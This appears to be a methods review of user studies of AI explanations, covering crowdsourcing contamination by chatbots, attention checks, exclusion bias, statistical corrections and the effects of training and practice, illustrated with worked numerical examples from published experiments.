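Researchers can rely more on findings that do not depend on either side. Xu and Malkin, for example, used their own detection method and also found a very large difference between MTurk and Prolific.

Westwood suggests that researchers may have to go back to student samples and to recruiting people by postal address. However, Douglas and colleagues found undergraduates less attentive than people on Prolific.

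### Studies that relied on MTurk

MTurk remained popular long after its problems were known. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed researchers, mostly in language technology, between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 47 had used MTurk and 53 had used Prolific. These 100 researchers most often wanted to evaluate the output of AI models, and 44 of them had noticed AI-written answers in their data.

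Interpretability studies with MTurk workers appeared as late as 2024, including Senoner and colleagues' circuit-board experiment and Ehsan and colleagues' comparison of robots that explained their moves. Tambwekar and Gombolay's 2023 study of a simulated car also used MTurk.

The 2025 and 2026 contamination rates do not apply directly to these experiments. Data collected before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 cannot contain its answers, though it can contain answers from scripted bots and fraudulent participants. In the circuit-board experiment, heatmaps clearly improved the crowdworkers' accuracy, which would be unlikely if most of them had clicked at random. Rankings and ratings cannot provide similar evidence of effort because they have no right answer.

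Now that Amazon has announced MTurk's closure, a team that wants to repeat one of these studies has to recruit elsewhere. If the result changes, it will be hard to tell whether the original result was wrong or the new participants are different.

### What a chatbot does to the explanation effect

An AI-written answer can change what an interpretability study measures, whereas in many surveys it only adds an opinion that nobody holds. Suppose a participant has to predict a classifier's output from a list of LIME weights, and pastes the list into a chatbot. The chatbot adds up the weights and returns the right answer. The researchers then record that the explanation helped a person, although only the chatbot used it.

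If a share *a* of participants do this, in equal proportions with and without the explanation, then

*measured effect = (1 − a) × effect on people + a × effect on the chatbot*

Suppose that the explanation really improves people's accuracy by 2 percentage points. In the table, the effects on the chatbot are invented, but the shares are close to those that Sehgal and colleagues and Xu and Malkin found.

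| Share using a chatbot | Measured effect if the chatbot gains 20 points | Measured effect if the chatbot gains nothing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +2.2 | +2.0 |
| 8% | +3.4 | +1.8 |
| 84% | +17.1 | +0.3 |

An explanation might not improve a chatbot's predictions if the chatbot could already predict the output without it. This could easily happen when the model under study is also a language model, because the chatbot may give the same answer regardless of the explanation's quality.

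At 1%, the distortion is negligible. At 8%, it could make a weak explanation look considerably better than it is.

The bias can be worse if chatbot use differs between conditions. Explanations make a task longer and give people more to read, which may lead more of them to use a chatbot. Suppose people are right 60% of the time with or without the explanation, and a chatbot is right 90% of the time. If 2% of the control group and 10% of the explanation group use a chatbot, the groups' average accuracy will be 60.6% and 63.0%. The explanation will appear to raise accuracy by 2.4 points even though it has no effect.

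Chatbots can also hide differences between novices and experts. Ford and Keane's participants missed many errors in Kannada digits because they could not read the script. A participant today could send a screenshot to a chatbot that reads Kannada, and a comparison with fluent readers would then understate how much knowing the script matters.

The standard defences against AI use are weakest when participants choose between fixed options, as they mostly do in simulation studies. Prolific's detector for AI-written answers screens only open-ended questions. Sehgal and colleagues found that about half of the AI-assisted submissions contained fixed choices, ratings or exact answers. Keystroke records don't reveal AI use when someone reads an answer in one window and clicks on it in another. Recording how often people leave the page can hint at AI use, but Xu and Malkin found that it missed many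 suspected AI users and flagged many innocent people.

Blocking copy and paste did not solve the problem on MTurk, where 29% of participants then gave one-word or irrelevant answers to open-ended questions. Asking people not to use AI costs nothing. None of the 50 Prolific participants whom Xu and Malkin asked were flagged, compared with four of the 50 who were not asked, but this difference could be due to chance.

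Because a few workers account for most of the AI assistance, choosing participants carefully may work better. Celebi and colleagues recommend running a short initial study, then inviting only the people who gave good data to take part in the main study. This could also exclude less able participants, so researchers should report how the invited group differs from the rest.

Before recruiting anyone, researchers can also give the task to several chatbots, with and without the explanation, to estimate the chatbot's gain in the formula above. If that gain is close to the gain measured in participants, a small amount of hidden AI use will hardly change the result.

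AI help sometimes belongs in the experiment. A loan officer who will have a chatbot at work may well ask it what an explanation means. A study of such work should give participants the chatbot and record what they ask it, with and without the explanation, so that the results include the chatbot's contribution.

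## Attention checks and excluded participants

A real person who answers without a chatbot may still not be paying attention. Researchers use attention checks to find such people and usually exclude them from the analysis. This removes random answers, but it can also remove attentive people who found the explanation confusing.

### What each check detects

| Check | What it detects | Who else may fail |
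|---|---|---|
| Instructed-response item: a question whose wording includes the answer, such as "choose 'disagree' here" | People who do not read the questions | Attentive people who slip once |
| Comprehension check: a question about the task or material | People who have misunderstood it | People who read carefully but found the material hard |
| Catch trial: a very easy item of the real task | People who are guessing or have stopped trying | People who lack the skill that the task requires |
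| Minimum time | People who click straight through | Unusually fast readers |
| Maximum time | People who took a break | Slow, careful readers |
| Response-pattern rule, such as a limit on repeating one answer | People who keep clicking in the same place | People who really do think every item deserves the same answer |

None of these reliably stops an AI agent. Westwood's agent passed nearly every standard check.

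Instructed-response items are the easiest attention checks to pass, but requiring participants to pass every one can still exclude attentive people. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, Cau and Spano (2025) had people on Prolific decide on loan applications with different kinds of AI help. They analysed only the 288 people who passed all five items. If an attentive person fails 2% of such items, they have about a 10% chance of failing at least one of five (1 − 0.98⁵).

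Comprehension checks are harder than attention checks. Łajewska, Spina and colleagues (2024), in *Explainability for Transparent Conversational Information-Seeking*, asked MTurk workers to rate ten answers from a search assistant and to pick the best summary of each from three sentences. The researchers rejected anyone who picked four or more wrong summaries. Someone choosing at random would have about a 2% chance of passing, but someone who read all ten answers and misunderstood four would also fail.

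### From 133,310 trials to 76,000

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, combined several kinds of check in a study of whether individual units are easier to understand in larger and newer image classifiers. MTurk workers did Borowski and colleagues' task, using example images to choose which of two new photographs strongly activates a unit. They were right about 80% of the time when the examples were photographs, and none of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

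Workers had to live in one of six English-speaking countries and have at least 2,000 approved tasks and a 99% approval rate. Each did at least five practice trials, 40 real trials and five catch trials. The researchers used a worker's data only if the worker:

- solved the practice trials in at most three attempts
- spent at least 15 seconds on the instructions
- got at least four of the five catch trials right
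- took between 135 and 2,500 seconds overall
- did not choose the same position on the screen (upper or lower) in more than 90% of trials

The time limits were generous. The pay was $2.79 at a target rate of $15 an hour, so the researchers expected the task to take about 11 minutes. The minimum time was a fifth of that, or less than three seconds per trial, and the maximum was almost four times the expected time.

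The catch trials were also fairly lenient on their own. With two options per trial, a participant who guesses has a 19% chance of getting at least four of five right (6 of the 32 possible outcomes). The same participant has about a 9% chance of getting all five practice trials right within three attempts, and so less than a 2% chance of passing both checks. But someone who concentrates during practice, then loses interest and guesses, still has a 19% chance of passing the catch trials.

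Of the 133,310 trials that Zimmermann and colleagues collected, 76,000 (57%) passed every check. They kept recruiting until 63 people had passed for each network and type of example image. They also published the responses that failed, which lets other researchers test whether stricter or looser rules would change the results.

### Exclusion rates in other studies

Losing 43% of the data is not unusual, but some studies lose far less. In *Neighboring Words Affect Human Interpretation of Saliency Explanations* (Jacovi, Schuff and colleagues, 2023), MTurk workers rated how important a highlighted word was to a model, and the shading of the words next to it influenced their ratings. Each worker rated words in 150 sentences and had to pass three hidden attention checks. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) tested whether people on Prolific feel they understand charts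 such as SHAP plots better when a language model explains the charts in words. It used two attention checks and an honesty question.

| Study | Failed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Zimmermann and colleagues | 57,310 of 133,310 trials | 43% |
| Łajewska and colleagues | 113 of 273 submissions | 41% |
| Truss and colleagues, main sample | 53 of 128 people | 41% |
| Truss and colleagues, earlier sample | 22 of 63 people | 35% |
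| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | 5 of 21 people | 24% |
| Jacovi and colleagues, random highlights | 12 of 76 people | 16% |
| Jacovi and colleagues, SHAP highlights | 0 of 36 people | 0% |

These rates don't reliably measure how careless participants were, because each team set its own rules. Łajewska and colleagues rejected two in five submissions even though they required participants to have more than 5,000 approved tasks and an approval rate above 97%. Truss and colleagues had a similar failure rate on Prolific, which generally supplies better data than MTurk.

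Failure rates can differ even when the platform and the checks stay the same. All twelve failures in Jacovi and colleagues' study came from the experiment with random highlights. If the two groups of workers had been equally likely to fail, the probability of this would have been about 0.7%. A pilot study may therefore be a poor guide to how many participants the main study will exclude.

### How random answers hide an effect

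Suppose that an explanation raises people's accuracy on a two-choice task from 60% to 70%, but that 30% of participants answer at random. If *r* is the share who answer at random, then

*measured accuracy = (1 − r) × accuracy of attentive people + r × 50%*

This gives 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 50% = 57% without the explanation and 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 50% = 64% with it. The measured effect is 7 points instead of 10.

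| | Without explanation | With explanation | Effect | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone pays attention | 60% | 70% | 10 points | about 350 |
| 30% answer at random | 57% | 64% | 7 points | about 760 |

The last column assumes one answer per person and an 80% chance of detecting the effect. The required sample size is inversely proportional to the square of the effect, so shrinking the effect to 0.7 of its true size roughly doubles the sample. (It slightly more than doubles here because accuracies closer to 50% also vary more.)

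Perfect checks would remove only the random answers. Researchers would then have to recruit about 505 people per group to end up with 350, a third fewer than they would need if they kept everyone. The saving is worthwhile, but a team that can afford a larger sample can also overcome dilution without excluding anybody.

#### When people who fail still show the effect

Truss and colleagues' results show that people who fail attention checks do not necessarily answer at random. Their registered main analysis kept all 128 participants. On a five-point scale, the written explanations raised participants' ratings of their own understanding by 0.352 points in the full sample and by 0.378 points among the 75 who passed every check. Trust rose by 0.256 and 0.278 points, respectively.

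If the other 53 people had rated the charts at random, their average gain would have been about zero, and the full sample's gain would have been 0.378 × 75 ÷ 128 = 0.22 points. The actual gain was 0.352, so those 53 people must have gained about 0.32 points on average, with a margin of error of roughly 0.2. In the earlier sample, where participants read explanations by an older model, the people who failed gained about as much as those who passed.

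One possible reason is that the checks caught attentive people who had made a single slip. Another is that people can rate an explanation highly without reading it. Participants spent only about 5% longer on pages with written explanations, although the explanations had six parts. The text may have helped them work out the chart faster, or many of them may have skimmed it and given a higher rating because the page looked more helpful. Testing whether participants could predict the model's output would help distinguish these possibilities. It would also be a harder test of the checks, since people who have not read an explanation are unlikely to predict better because of it.

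### How exclusions can create an effect

Excluding people can also make a useless explanation look helpful. Suppose half the participants score 80% on a task and the other half 60%, with or without an explanation. The researchers randomly assign 100 people to a control group and 100 to a group that sees the explanation, and apply their checks at the end. The checks remove 10% of the weaker participants in the control group, but 50% in the explanation group, where there is more to read and misunderstand.

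| | Control group | Explanation group |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger participants left (score 80%) | 50 of 50 | 50 of 50 |
| Weaker participants left (score 60%) | 45 of 50 | 25 of 50 |
| Average score of everyone | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Average score after exclusions | 70.5% | 73.3% |

The explanation now seems to raise accuracy by 2.8 points, although it has no effect on anyone. Recruiting more people does not correct this estimate and only narrows the margin of error around it.

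The risk is greatest when the check depends on the material that differs between groups. Łajewska and colleagues assigned workers to one of ten conditions, some of which added explanations to the assistant's answers, and then tested whether workers could summarise those answers. Workers may have failed more often in the conditions with explanations because they had more to read. The researchers replaced rejected workers so that each condition had 16, so the equal group sizes do not show whether each condition had the same number of rejections.

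A fixed time limit can have the same effect, because participants who are given an explanation have more to read. An upper limit is more likely to exclude slow readers in that group, and a lower limit is more likely to exclude fast readers in the group without an explanation.

Zimmermann and colleagues compared people who saw photographs with people who saw synthetic images. If the synthetic images were more confusing, more of the weaker participants in that group may have failed the checks and been excluded, which would have raised the group's average score. Photographs still gave better results for every network tested with both, so this bias could not explain their advantage. The bias is a greater concern for the finding that the networks hardly differ, because excluding more weak participants on the least interpretable networks would make those networks look better. The practice and catch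 trials used hand-picked images, which probably reduced these differences in exclusion.

*Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* excluded participants based directly on how well they did the task. It removed five of the 21 people because their descriptions of both network units were missing or vague, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". In an interpretability study, such answers may be accurate reports that the unit is hard to interpret.

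That study then compared how well the remaining people and a language model predicted which parts of new images would activate each unit. Dropping the people with the vaguest descriptions probably raised the human average, but the language model still did better on both units, so the exclusions do not undermine that comparison. They could, however, make the units look easier for people to understand than they are.

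Excluding participants equally from both groups can still change the result if the explanation affects people differently. In the earlier example, where the explanation harms novices and helps experts, the average effect was −1.6 points when 80% of participants were novices. If a difficult comprehension check removes half the novices from both groups, two novices remain for every expert and the average effect is zero. That estimate is correct for the remaining participants but not for the population the researchers set out to study.

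### When to check and what to report

The simplest protection is to check people before randomly assigning them to groups, so that excluding weaker participants affects both groups about equally. Researchers can even use catch trials at this stage, as long as everyone sees the same items without explanations.

Cau and Spano gave three of their five checks before assigning people to a type of AI help and two afterwards. The later two were simple instructed-response items unrelated to the explanations, so they are unlikely to have caused much bias. But the last check came after eight practice loans, and by then people with more complicated screens may have been more tired than the others.

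An attention check at the start of a study cannot detect participants who lose interest halfway through. Researchers can keep including catch trials during the main task and report how many participants fail them in each group, while keeping those participants in the main analysis. Bonuses for correct answers may also reduce the number who stop trying.

In a within-subjects design, such as the one Truss and colleagues used, excluding a participant removes their answers from every condition, so it cannot leave stronger participants in one condition than in another. Excluding individual answers, for example because they took too long, can still unbalance the conditions.

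Another option is to let people who fail a check try again. *Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) reports two versions of an experiment in which people predicted whether speed-dating couples would want a second date. In the first, with 800 people on MTurk, anyone who failed basic attention checks unrelated to the task could not continue. In the second, 711 people on Prolific answered questions about the instructions. Those who made a mistake learned which answer was wrong and tried again until they got everything right.

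Allowing retries keeps people who misunderstood the instructions at first, but people who guess can also pass eventually. The main results were similar in both experiments. Telling people the true outcome after each prediction increased their trust in the AI by about 0.3 standard deviations, while explanations had a smaller and less reliable effect. The similarity is mildly reassuring about the choice of check, but the platform, screen design and base pay also changed between experiments, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the checks.

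#### Registering the rules

Researchers should publish their exclusion rules before they collect data. Five optional rules can be combined in 32 ways, giving up to 32 different samples to analyse. A team that tries several and reports the most impressive result will find false effects more often than its p-values imply, even if each rule is sensible.

Exclusion rules need to be stated exactly. In Zimmermann and colleagues' paper, the main text says that participants had to get the practice trials right within two attempts, but the appendix says three. This may only be a slip in wording, but the two rules could produce different samples.

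A team may find a good reason to depart from its registered plan. Ahn and colleagues measured trust by how far people moved their prediction towards the AI's. They excluded answers where the two predictions started within 15 percentage points of each other, because there was little room to move. They had registered a limit of 5 points, so they reported the change and repeated the analysis with several limits. The main conclusions held, but the small effect of explanations on trust depended on the limit.

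#### Comparing results with and without exclusions

Reporting results with and without the excluded participants helps readers judge which problem is more likely. If the results are similar, as in Truss and colleagues' study, the exclusions matter little to the conclusion. If the effect is larger after exclusions and both groups lost a similar share of people, a plausible explanation is that random answers had diluted the effect. In the example with 30% random answers, removing them would raise the effect from 7 to 10 points.

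If many more people were excluded from the explanation group, the analysis that keeps everyone is safer. In the example of a useless explanation, that analysis correctly gives an effect of zero, while the analysis with exclusions gives 2.8 points. Random answers may make the safer analysis underestimate a real effect, but they will not create a false one unless they are more common in one group.

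### Adjusting for careless answers without excluding people

Researchers can also keep everyone and correct for careless answers statistically. If attentive people get every catch trial right and the others guess between two options, then

*share answering at random = 2 × (1 − average accuracy on catch trials)*

An average of 85% on the catch trials implies that 30% of participants are guessing. Dividing the measured effect of 7 points by 0.7, the share who aren't guessing, recovers the true effect of 10 points. This works only if people are equally likely to guess in both groups. The division also widens the margin of error in the same proportion, so the effect is no easier to detect.

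Another kind of model adjusts separately for each participant's rating habits. Jacovi and colleagues used one so that any participants who gave high ratings to every word would not distort the estimated effect of neighbouring words.

#### Estimating which answers are right

In *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tested short descriptions, such as "lizard", of what units in image classifiers respond to. MTurk workers marked which images contained the thing described. The researchers used a statistical model to combine answers from several workers and measured how closely the answers matched the unit's activity.

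Workers made mistakes on about 13% of images, which is a serious problem when few images contain the thing described. If 10 of 1,000 images contain a lizard, workers will mark about 9 of them, but will also mark about 129 images with no lizard.

The model starts with a prior, an estimate of how likely the image is to contain a lizard before anyone has looked at it. It then updates this estimate with each worker's answer:

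*odds after the answers = odds before × (0.87 ÷ 0.13)^(number of yes answers − number of no answers)*

Each "yes" therefore multiplies the odds by about 6.7, and each "no" divides them by the same amount. With two workers, the results are:

| Answers | Probability if the prior is 1% | Probability if the prior is 50% | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two yes | 31% | 98% | Yes |
| One yes, one no | 1% | 50% | No |
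| Two no | 0.02% | 2% | No |

For a rare object such as a lizard, two "yes" answers count as weak evidence in the model, because it is more likely that both answers are wrong than that the image contains a lizard. A majority vote would count the image as containing one.

Oikarinen and colleagues tried two priors. One gave every image a 1% chance, and the other came from SigLIP, an AI model that estimates how well a text matches an image. With the SigLIP prior, they needed about a fifth as many answers to reach the same accuracy. With the 1% prior, the method was only about as good as a majority vote. Most of the reduction therefore came from using SigLIP rather than from modelling human error better.

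The prior also affected how the descriptions compared. SigLIP had helped to produce the winning descriptions, so using it again as a prior may have favoured them. They came first with both priors, but on one of the two networks their lead almost doubled with the SigLIP prior. On the other network, the method in second place depended on the prior.

The model also assumes that all workers have the same error rate, although some are more careful than others, and that they are as likely to miss a lizard as to see one that is not there. A more elaborate model could estimate each person's error rate from how often they disagree with the rest, but this requires more answers per person.

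The model's most important assumption is that people make mistakes independently. If most workers think a salamander is a lizard, asking more of them only increases the model's confidence in the wrong answer. Oikarinen and colleagues measured the 13% error rate on things that are easy to recognise, so the rate could be higher for specialised descriptions. They acknowledge that these may require expert raters.

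This approach suits labelling tasks, where researchers want to know what is in the image and human mistakes make that harder to determine. In a simulation study, participants' mistakes are part of the result. If an explanation leads attentive people to predict the wrong output, a model that treats their answers as noise will hide the explanation's harm.

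## Instructions, practice and feedback

Attentive participants may still predict a model's behavior badly because nobody has taught them how. Researchers use the word "training" both for a page of instructions and for twenty practice rounds. Training can involve four kinds of learning.

| What people learn | Example | Would an intended user know it? |
|---|---|---|
| The interface | Where to click to see the explanation | Yes, after a few days of use |
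| The domain | What a collapsed lung looks like on an X-ray | Professionals would, but members of the public often would not |
| How to read an explanation | That red words count towards "fake" and green words against it | Only if somebody teaches them or they work it out |
| The model's habits | That an image classifier labels any animal on snow a wolf | Gradually, from using the model |

Users see a model's output on every case, so they soon learn what output to expect. Learning when the model is wrong can take longer because they need the true answer. Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) note in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?* that the outcome of a bail decision can take a long time to appear. A study that reveals the true answer after every case gives participants feedback that many users would get late or never, which could change the result. In Berger and colleagues' reanalysis, people who saw explanations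 tended to do well with an AI only in experiments that gave such feedback.

### Tutorials for spotting fake reviews

Lai and colleagues tested whether tutorials help people tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes, which MTurk workers had written without staying at the hotel. A simple classifier that adds up word weights was right 86% of the time. In this classifier, the word "Chicago" counts toward a "fake" verdict, because people who imagine a stay tend to name the city instead of specific places in it.

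In the first experiment, the researchers split 480 MTurk workers at random into six groups of 80. One group had no tutorial. Another read rules taken from research papers, such as that genuine reviewers write more about the layout of the room. Three groups judged ten practice reviews and, after each, saw the true answer, the classifier's answer and its highlighted words. They differed only in how the researchers had chosen the ten reviews. The last group had both the rules and the practice reviews. Everyone then judged 20 new reviews without help.

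Accuracy was about 60% in these five tutorial groups, higher in each than in the group without a tutorial. The difference was statistically significant only for the rules and for the randomly chosen examples, so there was no sign that choosing examples carefully helped. Participants' opinions were a poor guide to how much a tutorial improved accuracy. About 90% of those who had both rules and examples called the tutorial useful, significantly more than in the group with random examples, but they were no more accurate than that group.

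In the second experiment, all participants had a tutorial, but the help they got while judging reviews varied. Accuracy rose to about 70% when the highlights were green for "genuine" and red for "fake", but highlights in a single colour made no clear difference. The two colours partly reveal the classifier's answer, so some of the improvement may come from participants counting colours, since a review full of red words is probably one that the classifier labelled fake.

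The third experiment varied the tutorial and the source of the highlights. The tutorial improved accuracy with all three kinds of highlight, and participants did better with highlights from the simple classifier than with either kind from BERT, a more complex language model. A team choosing between them would probably have made the same choice with or without a tutorial. But every participant saw highlights, so the experiment cannot show whether the tutorial made people better at using them or just better at spotting fakes.

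The researchers had also watched 16 engineering students do the task while thinking aloud. Of the 12 who saw example reviews, seven relied on memorised words or patterns. One recited "My husband is deceptive, I is deceptive, Chicago is deceptive". This student had learned which words the classifier links to deception but little about fake reviews, and would probably misjudge a review of a New York hotel that compares it with one in Chicago. The classifier also happened to be right about the tutorial examples, so they gave no practice in noticing its mistakes.

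### Explanations in training or during the task

A year later, the same team varied the explanations separately in the two phases. Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, used two sets of criminal defendants, where participants predicted whether each person would reoffend or break the terms of their release, and a set of short biographies, where they chose one of five professions. Each task had 1,296 MTurk workers in six groups of 216:

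| Explanations in training | Explanations while deciding |
|---|---|
| None | None |
| Static | None |
| Static | Static |
| Interactive | None |
| Interactive | Static |
| Interactive | Interactive |

Static explanations coloured the important features. Interactive explanations also let people change the input, for example by changing a defendant's age or deleting a word from a biography, and see how the model's prediction changed.

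For the defendants, no group did significantly better than any other. For the biographies, the three groups that had help while deciding generally did better than the three that didn't. Seeing explanations only in training did not clearly help in any of the tasks, even though the group without explanations had just two training examples and the others had five or six.

Participants who had help while deciding saw the model's predicted answer as well as the explanations, so their improvement does not show that the explanations worked. On biographies similar to its training data, the model was right 84% of the time, while people without help were right 64% of the time. Participants could therefore improve just by copying the model's answer.

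It is unclear why training helped with hotel reviews but not here. The tasks differed, and the training was shorter here. Liu and colleagues had planned ten examples but cut the number after MTurk workers in a pilot found the training too long. Ten examples might have worked better, but fewer people might have paid attention to all of them.

### Learning a model's habits

In other experiments, people learn how a model behaves and then predict its output. Colin, Fel and colleagues ran this test with 1,150 MTurk workers and three image classifiers in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021). In each of three sessions, participants studied five images with the model's outputs, then predicted its outputs for seven new images. Some groups also saw heatmaps on the training images, but nobody saw them on the test images. Participants therefore had to work out a rule and apply it themselves.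 They could look back at the training images, so the task did not depend much on memory.

The first classifier distinguished huskies from wolves largely by the background, such as snow or grass. The second distinguished two families of leaves that look alike to most people. The table shows Grad-CAM heatmaps, which mark broad areas, and Saliency heatmaps, which mark fine details.

| | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
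|---|---|---|---|
| Huskies and wolves: accuracy without heatmaps | 55.7% | 66.2% | 62.9% |
| Effect of Grad-CAM | +21.9 points | +19.5 points | +21.2 points |
| Effect of Saliency | −1.8 points | +3.4 points | +10.4 points |
| Leaves: accuracy without heatmaps | 70.1% | 76.8% | 78.6% |
| Effect of Saliency | +13.1 points | +11.9 points | +3.8 points |

A team that stopped after one session would have concluded that Saliency was useless for huskies and wolves and very useful for leaves. By the third session, it looked more useful for huskies and wolves than for leaves. With about 30 people per group and seven answers each, the change between the first and third sessions has a margin of error of at least 11 to 13 points, so both shifts could be due to chance. Real effects are also plausible, since people may need time to make sense of a noisy heatmap, and a group without heatmaps may eventually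 work out the rule from the outputs alone.

On the third task, telling red foxes from kit foxes, no heatmap clearly helped in any session. The group without heatmaps did not improve with practice, scoring 58.8% in both the first and last sessions.

These results describe people who could already read a heatmap. Colin and colleagues had all participants practise on pictures of cats before assigning them to groups, and excluded those who failed to predict the model correctly on the first try. Excluding them is fair to all the groups, but it leaves out people who find heatmaps confusing, who would be among the users of a real system.

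#### Twenty rounds of feedback

Even with a perfect heatmap and a good deal of practice, many people still guess. In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) showed 200 people on Prolific a series of wavy lines and asked which of two classes an AI would assign to each. The AI was simulated, and it classified each line by whether one short stretch contained a peak or a valley. The rest of the line was full of similar bumps, so participants needed the heatmap to find the right stretch and then had to notice the shape there.

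Each participant had 20 training trials, seeing the AI's answer after each, and 20 test trials with a heatmap but no feedback. The groups differed in how much of the heatmap covered the right stretch.

| Heatmap on the right stretch | Accuracy in the test | Described the rule correctly | Described only the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 | 6 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 | 1 of 51 |
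| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 | 9 of 48 |

Participants averaged 69% correct with perfect heatmaps, but individual scores varied widely. Of the 51 participants, 23 got at least 16 of the 20 test trials right, while many of the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing. With 70% or 55% overlap, nobody got more than 15 right.

The participants who described only the heatmap may not have understood that they had to look at the line underneath. Some said, for example, that the AI focused on the "hot areas". A minute of instruction might have helped them more than another 20 trials. Other participants predicted well but named the wrong rule. They may have picked up the pattern without being able to put it into words.

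The study had no group without heatmaps, so it measured the effect of making an explanation more accurate rather than the effect of having one. It also did not vary the amount of training, so it is unclear whether more training would have helped the participants who were guessing to catch up.

### Practice can look like an explanation effect

People often improve at a task simply by doing it again. This is a problem for studies that test everyone first without explanations and then with them. Suppose that accuracy rises from 60% to 68%. It is tempting to credit the explanation with all 8 points. But if a second group repeats the task without explanations and rises from 60% to 65%, practice accounts for 5 points and the explanation for only 3:

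*explanation effect = (68% − 60%) − (65% − 60%) = 3 points*

Adding the second group means the study needs about four times as many people to keep the same margin of error, as it does when comparing experts with novices.

Hase and Bansal tested the same students before and after they saw explanations, but had no comparison group that saw none. They checked whether students who had scored unusually low by chance would have improved anyway, and found that this did not explain their main results. However, the students could also have improved through practice, which this check does not rule out. Colin and colleagues criticise the design for this reason, and their own group without heatmaps improved by 8.5 points on leaves between the first and third sessions. But that group saw new training images in each session, so it had more to learn from than students who studied the same examples twice.

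The published results suggest that practice had a limited effect in Hase and Bansal's study. Hase and Bansal report ten changes in accuracy, for five explanation methods on two kinds of data, which average about 3 points. If explanations did no harm on average, practice cannot have added much more than that. But even 3 points would matter, because subtracting them from LIME's 11.3-point gain on the income data would leave about 8, which is within the margin of error.

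Reusing a control group from an earlier study is cheaper than recruiting a new one, but less reliable. *CRAFT* (Fel, Picard and colleagues, 2022) used the same three-session test for explanations that show which visual concepts a model relies on, such as "snow", and where they appear. Participants who saw them scored 90.6%, 97.3% and 95.5% on huskies and wolves. The paper's figures for people without explanations match those of Colin and colleagues to the decimal, so they apparently come from the earlier participants. The two groups may have differed in attention or skill. Such differences are unlikely to explain the gap of more than 30 points on huskies and wolves, but they are a more serious concern for leaves, where the gap in the third session was only 7 points.

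### Counterbalancing, carry-over and fatigue

Researchers can also counterbalance the order, so that half the participants start with explanations and the other half start without them. If practice helps both halves equally, its effect cancels out. Counterbalancing fails if participants remember what they learned from the explanations after the explanations are removed, which is called carry-over.

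Suppose again that practice adds 5 points and the explanation adds 3:

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Group A | Without explanation: 60% | With explanation: 68% |
| Group B, if nothing carries over | With explanation: 63% | Without explanation: 65% |
| Group B, if everything carries over | With explanation: 63% | Without explanation: 68% |

If nothing carries over, average accuracy is 65.5% with the explanation and 62.5% without it, which gives the correct effect of 3 points. If everything carries over, the average without the explanation rises to 64%, and the estimated effect falls to 1.5 points. Comparing only the first rounds gives 3 points in both cases, but it discards half the data and makes the study a between-subjects design.

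Carry-over between conditions depends on what participants learn from the explanation. They learn little about the next circuit board from a heatmap that points to a missing component on this one, so researchers can safely switch heatmaps on and off for the same participant. But if a heatmap shows that a classifier relies on snow, participants can apply that rule to every later image. Lai and colleagues assigned each participant to only one condition because exposure to a tutorial "cannot be undone".

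Fatigue has the opposite effect to practice and makes whatever comes last look worse. Amarasinghe and colleagues ran the conditions of their fraud study in a fixed order, so both could have affected the comparison. Researchers can measure the combined effect with a group that repeats the task without explanations, provided that explanations don't make the session much more tiring. In Liu and colleagues' study, for example, participants with interactive explanations took about 12 minutes, compared with 7 for the others.

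Tired participants may also drop out. If more drop out of the group with longer training, those who remain in it may be more able or more motivated, which creates the same bias as uneven exclusions.

### When learning is the goal

Carry-over spoils a comparison when researchers want to know how well people do while they can see an explanation, but it is the effect to measure when the explanation is supposed to teach people something.

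*Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) compared three kinds of practice feedback in chess. MTurk workers solved up to ten practice puzzles and then, without help, up to five test puzzles. The puzzles used two tactics: forks, which attack two pieces at once, and pins, which stop a piece from moving because it shields a more valuable one. When workers made a wrong move in practice, they were shown the best move. One group got no explanation of it, a second got an empty one such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". The researchers wrote all the explanations themselves.

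Players scored more for using fewer moves and less time:

*score = 1 ÷ √(number of moves × seconds)*

| | No explanation | Empty explanation | Useful explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average practice score | 0.119 | 0.130 | 0.126 |
| Average test score | 0.110 | 0.102 | 0.129 |
| Test attempts included | 63 of 111 | 70 of 125 | 75 of 135 |

The group with empty explanations had the best average in practice and the worst in the test. Measuring only performance during practice would have made the empty explanations look best. For a puzzle solved in two moves, the test scores of 0.129 and 0.102 correspond to about 30 and 48 seconds.

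Useful explanations did significantly better than empty ones in the test, but not significantly better than none. The test also covered only the more successful attempts, because Shymanski and colleagues left out puzzles that players did not finish, spent more than five minutes on or made more than ten mistakes on. This reduced the number of people in the test from 97 to 70. About 56% of attempts were kept in every group, so useful explanations did not noticeably increase the share of puzzles that people solved within these limits, and may only have made successful players faster.

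None of the experiments in this section tested people days or weeks later. A tutorial that raises accuracy after ten minutes could have no effect a week later. People who see an explanation every day could also learn more from it than participants do in a single session.

### How much training to give

Too little training can make a useful method look ineffective. Many participants in Baer and colleagues' study scored close to chance even with perfect heatmaps, so an average over all of them understates how much the heatmaps can help people who know how to use them. Too little training can also bias a comparison towards the more familiar format. Most people can read a sentence without instruction, but they may need ten minutes of teaching before they can use a chart of SHAP values.

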